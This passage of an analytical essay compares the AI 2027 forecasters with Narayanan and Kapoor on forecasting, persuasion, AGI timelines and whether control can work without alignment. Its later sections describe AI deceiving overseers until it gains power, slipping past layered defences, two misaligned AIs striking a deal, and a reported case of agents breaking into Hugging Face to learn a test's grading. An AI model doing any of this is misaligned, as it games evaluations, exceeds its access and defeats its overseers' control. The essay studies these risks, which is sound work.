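- Decent forecast: 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

Even perfect judgment would improve on the decent forecast by only 0.01.

Based on this idea, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

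Alexander agrees that some error can't be eliminated but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. The best person in a city of a million usually surpasses the best in a village of 100, and better methods surpass both. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting formally in the 1980s and eventually identified "superforecasters", who were more accurate than anyone known before. Weighted averages of many forecasts and software for modelling probabilities came later. Alexander suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980 and at single superforecasters in 2010. But he concedes that they chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left to improve.

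In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such improvements fit their thesis, because they never treated human ability as fixed by biology, and they count people's tools, including AI, as part of it. They also didn't mean that irreducible error was fixed, since better polls make better forecasts possible. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the available information.

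This makes the claim clearer but harder to test. If the human team is allowed to use the best AI forecaster, the team can copy its answers and never do worse. The prediction could easily fail only under the original wording, which limits the team to "simple" tools.

In the debate, Kokotajlo offered a test of whether people are near the limit of possible performance in a field, and it is more useful than a list of past records. If a few people far outperform ordinary professionals, as he thinks they do in research, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to lie just above the best of them. If the top performers bunch together, as he thinks they might in plumbing, they may be approaching the limit.

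### Forecasting tournaments

In July 2026, AI seemed to have caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. Half of the benchmark consists of questions generated from data series such as share prices, which suit machines. But Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the other half, which takes its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

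Narayanan and Kapoor named a different comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. Good Judgment uses superforecasters to make forecasts for clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline among its own caveats. Good Judgment adds that the AI systems may rely on market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

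Dominus (2026) compared forecasts on the market questions with those prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and after a correction for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten the price it started from. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This result is consistent with a ceiling that both people and machines reach, but also with both having mostly copied the market.

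The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer test. In spring 2026, ten of its "Pros", chosen for their excellent records, forecast 99 questions that AI bots also answered. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots selected based on their results on other questions.

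For a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better. The table uses the scores Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the correct outcome in a single case where the Pros gave it 50%.

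| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability where Pros said 50% | Were the Pros clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but barely. The Pros as a group had a large, clear lead over the bots in mid-2025, but it had almost disappeared a year later. Individual Pros are losing ground too. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

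The tournament matches the prediction in using a team of trained people, but it differs in other ways. Many questions were not about geopolitics, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and nearly all concerned the next few months. The Pros may also have had more than simple tools, since de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI for research. If the Pros did too, people without AI might already be behind.

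Over the next few seasons, the bots' score should stay near zero if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, and become clearly positive if Alexander is right. The small improvement from spring to summer can't settle this, because it could easily be chance (p = 0.784). By Kokotajlo's test, the Pros' own scores give some support to a ceiling. Metaculus reported spring averages between 18.6 and 25.3 points for the ten of them, with widely overlapping margins of error. But people selected by a platform for the same excellence would probably have similar scores anyway.

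Alexander already considers the matter largely settled, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support "equal". For "beat", he relies partly on the Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. In July, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) described meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A profit like that would be hard to explain if people were already forecasting about as well as possible. But it might come from reacting quickly or finding neglected markets rather than from better judgment, and founders whose AIs lost money have less reason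 to talk about it.

De Neufville's explanation of why the bots improved is a bigger challenge to the essay. He used to think forecasting depended mainly on judgment, but now thinks people often use judgment because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour analysis that would take him a week, and one system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If he is right, forecasting resembles chess more than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, even though the extra computation hasn't yet put the bots ahead.

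The speed and cost of forecasting also matter. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars. An AI that was no more accurate but could answer thousands of questions a day would give its owner an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Narayanan and Kapoor want to judge technology by the power it brings, so by their own standard this advantage should count.

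### Persuasion against self-interest

The evidence on persuasion is much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which language models tried to persuade people. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they lost nothing by being persuaded. In others they gave up something small, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, and people often give to charity without any persuasion. The researchers themselves said they were measuring what the models could do, not running a "social science experiment". Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably conclude that we can learn little from such results about whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

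Alexander replies that someone who had only ever seen their native village couldn't have imagined a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. These examples show that charisma varies enormously. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider it critical that people be persuaded to act against their own interests, and the voters and customers these men persuaded weren't necessarily doing that.

A fair test would randomly assign people to an AI or a trained human persuader, give both the same time, and measure how often each got people to accept a real loss. Ethics rules would keep the losses small, so the frightening cases would remain untested. Equal time might also hide AI's main advantage, which is that it can keep working on many people for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "limited patience" as a minor human weakness that makes their prediction hard to state precisely, but it may not be minor. A swindler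 can work on only a few victims at once, whereas an AI could keep up a friendly correspondence with every official in a ministry for a year. It could do a great deal of harm without writing more persuasive messages than a person could.

### Whether capability brings power

Kokotajlo told Narayanan in the debate that his own argument would hold even if AI became only slightly better than the best people, as long as it was better at every relevant task, including acting independently in the world. Narayanan asked why a small advantage would transform anything. Kokotajlo compared such AI to a million aliens arriving on Earth, each a little better than the best human at everything, with a population that doubled every six months. At that rate they would outnumber humanity in about six and a half years.

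Narayanan answered that treating AI like an alien colony is "a choice" that people don't have to make, since it would mean letting whole groups of AI systems operate unsupervised and control resources. He also doubted that small advantages add up, because bottlenecks remain. For example, a faster surgeon is only one part of a hospital. Kokotajlo replied that a good enough organiser can often find a way around a bottleneck. He thinks SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing in an industry full of bottlenecks, and expects superintelligences to outdo SpaceX by a similar factor.

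The two men agreed on more when the host Ryan Sean Adams raised the difference between capability and power. Kokotajlo accepted that the two are separable in principle. He also pointed out that the AI in AI 2027 never escapes, and that it has power because people give it power. He expects companies with superintelligence to tell the government that China is building its own, and the government to let them put theirs to work. By then, he said, Narayanan would be writing op-eds against it and the president would be shouting him down. Kokotajlo wants people to intervene before anyone builds such systems, and thinks intervening would be practically hopeless by the spring of 2028 in the scenario.

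Narayanan thinks that fight can be won. He said far more Americans are apprehensive about AI than excited about it, so the companies would provoke a strong backlash if they sought that kind of partnership with government. He also thinks most of the decisions belong to the banks, hospitals, schools and law firms that use AI rather than to the companies that develop it. He said that if AI ever has legal authority or owns wealth, "we've already lost", whether or not a catastrophe follows. Kokotajlo said much the same about a society that has to rely on its superintelligences having the right values.

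So they mostly disagree about politics, and neither has much evidence about how a government would behave in a situation that has never arisen. Both also assume that AI would need people's consent. Adams had described power as the permissions people grant to AI, and Narayanan didn't object, but the essay defines it as the ability to change one's environment. By that definition, an AI that was good enough at breaking into computers, or at deceiving the people who guard them, would have power that nobody had granted. The persuasion prediction matters so much because, if it is wrong, people may consent to things they would otherwise have refused.

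Narayanan's confidence that most companies will reject large safety risks also depends on how far he thinks AI could exceed human abilities. He expects autonomous AI to make companies only slightly more efficient. Kokotajlo expects massive gains in many fields, and therefore enormous pressure to accept the risks. Narayanan made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem", and perhaps for purely robotic work. Those fields matter most in AI 2027, where AI first takes over the research and then the factories.

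## Whether dated scenarios are a sound way to forecast, and how the dates have moved

AI 2027 gives a month for nearly every step by which AI takes over its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor date very little, which the AI 2027 authors consider a deficiency in their framework. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that when the forecasters ask what the world will look like in 2027, the two answer that it will look much like 2025. The forecasters then ask about 2035, 2045, or whatever year AI will have transformed the world. Narayanan and Kapoor won't write that scenario, because they think scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the forecasters' worldview.

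### What a scenario can foresee

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. For example, many people had warned that AI would soon let campaigns manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this hadn't happened.

Their best evidence is Kokotajlo's own record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like". Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction. They say Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. He has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. In a comment on Newman's newsletter Second Thoughts, he pointed out that he made this mistaken prediction in the 2021 essay, not in AI 2027.

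In their foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the essay got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They credit it with predicting models that reason in written steps, the use of more computing power when a model answers, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping export controls on AI chips. The export controls were a political decision, so the distinction between what Kokotajlo could and couldn't foresee is less clear than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. One essay by one forecaster also can't establish a general rule.

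They also object that a dated story must assume the outcome of decisions people have not yet made. The scenario's ending does depend on one large choice, a committee's decision on whether to keep using Agent-4. But by then the company has automated its research and two governments have entered a race, and the story treats both steps as given. The AI 2027 authors can reply that they describe what people will probably do, and that they hope to start a conversation about how to reach a better outcome. If enough readers act on the warning, the forecast will turn out wrong, which the authors would presumably welcome.

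### The case for naming dates

AI 2027 admits that it attempts "an impossible task", which it compares to predicting how a third world war would go if it began in 2027. But it notes that the US military still finds it worthwhile to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Writing the whole story made its authors notice questions they had missed. Above all, they think that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that concrete ones let people judge years later who was right. They planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

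Adding concrete details to a scenario makes the full story very unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose what seemed most probable on the large questions and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story develop. Even if the guesses were much safer, a story with five independent details, each with a 60% chance of being right, would have only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of getting all five right. It therefore makes much more sense to grade such a scenario piece by piece than to ask whether it came true.

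Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more testable than its lack of dates suggests. They have said that strong AGI within a decade would count heavily against it, and Narayanan has made a prediction that depends on a condition instead of a date. He expects no discontinuity even if AI can do every task in most cognitive jobs, because people will still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He cites software as a precedent. Many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. He says many teams have reached that point and neither has happened.

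A conditional forecast like this is legitimate, and in some ways better than a date, because it specifies what to look for. But "discontinuity" is as vague here as in his keynote, and a government passing a budget also needs some idea of when to expect it. AI 2027 makes predictions that are easier to prove wrong.

The AI Futures Project's milestones are also hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will be able to resolve predictions about the future unless the field gets much better at measuring the present. The project defines its Automated Coder as AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so outsiders will have to infer whether the milestone has been reached.

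### Why the story is set in 2027

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, was 2027 when the team started the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team kept 2027 in the scenario because they still thought it the most likely single year (the mode), which can be earlier than the median.

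| When AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 17% | 22% |
| 2028 | 14% | 36% |
| 2029 | 11% | 47% |
| 2030 | 9% | 56% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 26% | 82% |
| After 2040, or never | 18% | 100% |

No single year is more likely for AGI's arrival than 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and there is a 78% chance that AGI arrives after 2027 or never. The 50% point falls later than 2027 because AGI could arrive decades after that year but only a year or two before it. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, therefore suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

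Setting the story in the single most likely year is defensible as long as readers know that the year was chosen that way. Many didn't, which is unsurprising given that the title names a year. The team added a clarifying note to the foreword in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### The grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first months with what actually happened. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast progress was moving relative to the scenario. They concluded that progress overall was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

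The predictions behind that average varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at almost exactly the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

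Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and reported the lower figure. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on pace. One miss was the race between American companies, where the leader was zero to two months ahead, compared with three to nine in the scenario.

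We can work out what the 65% figure implies by counting months from April 2025. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after that April, at the start of 2027, and ends about 33 months after it, at the end of 2027.

- Start: 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which is December 2027
- End: 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which is July 2029

The forecasters first estimated that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in training computing power and research staff, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

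Newman objected that the most important quantity in the forecast, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo answered that his team had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, which shifted the whole trend line down but left its slope roughly as predicted. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, which makes it "more of an educated guess". Newman corrected his article, but his objection still has some force, because a lower starting point puts actual progress behind the scenario's schedule.

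By July, a preliminary look at newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said coding automation would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace. Part of the improvement may have come from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow.

The August review also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about social effects. The team's biggest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. Their technical predictions were mostly late, but one political prediction hadn't begun to come true. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, and the team wrote that, as far as they could tell, it had not done so.

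Dividing every date by a constant assumes that the scenario gets the events right and only their timing wrong. The part graded so far can't establish that, because both sides expect much the same until strong AGI arrives. Lifland thinks some evidence will separate the two views before then, but worries that people won't respond to it because it may not be obvious. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to which view is right because, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains, someone can expect AGI to come late without expecting slow benchmark progress, for example if they think benchmarks reveal little about how near AGI is.

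### Three milestones and their dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, and comparing a date for one with a date for another causes much confusion. An Automated Coder only has to replace human software engineers at an AI company. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to choose and interpret experiments as well as a top human team. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything. The table lists the three separately. The dates are medians except in the November 2026 rows.

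| Milestone | Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (team) | 35–65% before 2028 (team) |
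| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

Even this record isn't perfectly uniform. Kokotajlo's April 2025 figure was originally for "the intelligence explosion", which the AI Futures Project files under AGI.

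The dates moved later during 2025. Lifland attributes his own changes partly to corrections to the team's original model and partly to early results from its replacement. In December, the AI Futures Project released the finished replacement, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the original model had.

The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time they take a person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. Growing from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so with steady doubling every four months, the lower requirement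 alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

By August the team had stopped relying on time horizons alone, since nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation. Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and put full automation at a factor of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the excess about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting factor. Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of 4, which would give about September 2027. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downward, and starting from 1.2 would give about May 2029.

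Kokotajlo's final median was earlier than May 2028 because he used a fuller model, in which the doubling speeds up. He found it striking that methods based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue gave him almost the same date. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. From August on, their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

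The ranges around these medians were wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should plan for a range like this rather than a single year.

### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic. In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, they had placed this milestone around July 2027, so they had returned to roughly the scenario's date.

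They used several methods to reach the new date:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027, even with no further acceleration.
- Extending a graph from Anthropic of how much research work AI does gave late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report gave mid-2028.
- Running their own model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a match with a lower speed-up in May 2026.

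These results span more than a year, but they are less independent than they look because so much of the data comes from Anthropic. Narayanan drew a very different conclusion from what seems to be the same graph. He noted that its highest level of automation was still at zero, and argued that handing tasks to AI is several steps removed from faster progress and even further from an intelligence explosion.

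The team's claim to be five months ahead of the scenario came from the same model. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, the team used the model to reproduce the scenario's trend, which doesn't reach the current speed-up from AI until around April 2027. In February, the speed-up had been the measure furthest behind schedule. So the largest change in the forecasts came from a new estimate of a quantity close to the one Lifland had called an educated guess. The estimate may be right, but it could easily change again.

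### How readers took the revisions

When the dates moved later, newspapers reported a retreat. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent and others published similar stories. The AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared an old forecast of the most likely year with a new estimate based on a median, and had presented a model run with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. It also conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The newspapers exaggerated the change, but Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had moved by more than two years.

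Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself. If forecasters can predict that their next revision will be to a later date, they should already have moved the date, so honest revisions should go in both directions. Kokotajlo's revisions have gone both ways. His median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then later to the end of 2030, and then earlier again.

The November revision drew the opposite complaint from Mowshowitz. He agreed with its direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and he worried that some people now treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along.

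Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, went further, although he had earlier written a largely supportive explainer of METR's report. He argued that evidence about automating AI research can support an earlier date for a Superhuman AI Researcher but is barely relevant to the next step, Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People who expect that step to take long usually do so because they think AI will lack data from other fields, which METR didn't study. He is right that the two dates need separate evidence. He also distrusts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

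Other critics questioned what the forecasts measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared AI 2027's projections for the length of tasks AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected length was more than 100 times either company's own figure. The forecast was about METR's test tasks, which are tidier than real work, so the gap doesn't quite show that the prediction failed. But it does suggest that AI could keep pace with the scenario on those tasks while remaining far less useful in an actual research team. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where AI may be further ahead.

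AI 2027 was unusual among forecasts, though, in predicting faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Todd's own numbers for the end of 2026 were also too low, even though readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much progress, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

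## Whether control can protect people without alignment

The forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, which would give companies about a year to learn how to keep one safe. The AI 2027 authors think the outcome would depend heavily on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control without alignment, and they say in their guide that doing so requires no scientific breakthrough.

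### Keeping power away from AI

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. AI first gains power as it becomes more capable, and people then lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so people have to prevent one of these steps. Most people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, and they work on making sure it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and think people can keep AI from gaining that power.

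They complain that discussions of control concentrate on two extremes. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI itself. At the other extreme, a person approves every action, which wastes most of the benefit of automation. Before long the person approves everything without looking, or a less careful competitor takes the business. Between these extremes there are many other methods, most of which engineers already use:

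- Auditors test a system before release, and again at intervals, to see how well it does its job.
- Monitoring alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, so nobody has to watch every step.
- Under "least privilege", a rule from computer security, a system can reach only the data and tools its task requires.
- A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets tightened such rules after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part.
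- A simpler, more reliable AI supervises a more capable one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to adopt methods for controlling AI mostly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done well. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. But car crashes are easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that social media companies largely escaped this kind of discipline, partly because harm is so hard to trace to their products. The argument from self-interest is therefore convincing only where outsiders can see the failures.

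### Phishing and espionage

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get into someone's account, to explain where they would put defences. An attacker might use AI to search social media for employees of a large company, collect personal details about them and write each one a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A request for a persuasive email could be for a fraud or an advertising campaign, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them. If the developer made the model refuse all such requests, honest users would lose a useful tool. Giving the model enough information about users to infer their intentions would violate least privilege and create a new way for personal data to leak.

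The better defences are on the email recipient's side. Mail filters catch suspicious messages, browsers block malicious websites, operating systems prevent unauthorised access, and employers train their staff to be careful. People developed these defences over decades against human criminals, and the same defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

This is a good argument about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor extend it to misalignment, where no user means harm but the AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions. A well-defended power station, for example, is harder to break into whatever the intruder's motive. They also argue that no organisation would trust an AI with important decisions before it had done well at less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down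 long before it ran anything important.

But a system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and the outside defences remain if both methods fail.

Alexander disputes the extension to misalignment in his reply for the AI Futures Project. He doubts that companies test as carefully as the paperclip example assumes, since Grok's owner told the chatbot to avoid political correctness without checking how literally it would take the instruction. He objects mainly to the comparison with phishing. He borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and common sense protect most people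 from everyone else, but nothing protects them from Mossad.

Organisations that do have to worry about such an enemy add methods from espionage to their computer security. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. In ordinary security, people can assume that the spam filter isn't secretly working for the spammers, and that no criminal will spend a government's budget on attacking them or overthrow the laws that protect them. Alexander thinks none of these assumptions would be safe against a hostile superintelligence. He would rather use alignment to make sure that a superintelligence never becomes hostile.

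Mail filters protect people from strangers, but a company gives its AI agents access to its systems so that they can work there. A misaligned agent is therefore more like a spy inside an intelligence agency than like the sender of a phishing email. Intelligence agencies don't rely on loyalty alone. They also follow the rule of least privilege, limiting what each employee can see so that one traitor can't betray everything. Such limits work reasonably well partly because a spy is only about as capable as the people trying to catch him.

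### How much more capable the AI is than its overseers

The dispute depends on whether AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if it won't, the control problem becomes much more tractable, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. They concede that building a "galaxy brain" and then trying to keep it in a box would be terrifying.

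Alexander agrees that control is an important part of any safety plan while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. He says control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but he doesn't think it will stay that limited. The two sides disagree about control because they disagree about whether AI can greatly exceed human abilities, so better arguments about audits or mail filters won't settle the matter.

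A hypothetical example shows why relative capability matters so much. Suppose a company has three defences, each of which stops 90% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Independent failure may be a fair assumption for a system that makes mistakes at random. But if the defences share a weakness, so that the same 10% of actions defeat all three, the second and third add nothing. A system that understood the defences better than the people who built them could choose its actions from that 10% and avoid all three defences.

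AI could also outmatch its overseers through speed and numbers. Alexander argues that even if superintelligence is impossible, people will face AIs as capable as the brightest humans, running many times faster and in as many copies as anyone wants. AI as Normal Technology argues that very few real tasks require superhuman speed. When one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. This is reassuring for reactors, where engineers can specify in advance what the tool should do, but less so for AI research, where a supervisor would have to judge thousands of unfamiliar experiments.

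Narayanan and Kapoor would give human supervisors AI to help them, but this helps only if the supervisors can trust it. Alexander points out that if the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned, people have no defence. Near the end of AI 2027's race branch, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other country, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Alexander allows in a footnote that people might be able to defend themselves if only some AIs were misaligned, but he worries that all of them will be misaligned unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

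The essay's proposal to have simpler AI supervise more capable AI partly answers this. A supervisor as simple as a spam filter can't plot against anyone, but it may not understand what the more capable system is doing. As the supervised AI improves, the supervisor will probably have to improve too, and people will need some reason to trust it. Control may then require at least some success at alignment.

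### What both sides signed in November 2025

In the joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues agree on more of this than the earlier exchange suggests. The signers all say that alignment is unsolved for current systems and that, on the current trajectory, AI will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They therefore don't want anyone to rely on alignment as the last or only defence. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also oppose letting today's AI control critical systems.

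Both sides gave some ground. The AI 2027 team endorsed Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to withhold power from AI systems, and called for control mechanisms that work even if alignment remains unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed more research on alignment, including work on understanding models' internals and on keeping their written reasoning useful to monitors. They also accepted that evaluations often miss misalignment, which weakens the paperclip example because it relies on an organisation's early tests to expose a bad system.

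The signers still disagree about how much later AI systems will need alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call alignment helpful but expect other kinds of control to help manage the effects of AI as people deploy it. The AI 2027 authors think this is true only of weaker systems. They expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment extremely important for strong AGI. They also say in a note that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled, but that nobody is close to showing this.

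### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how the test was graded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

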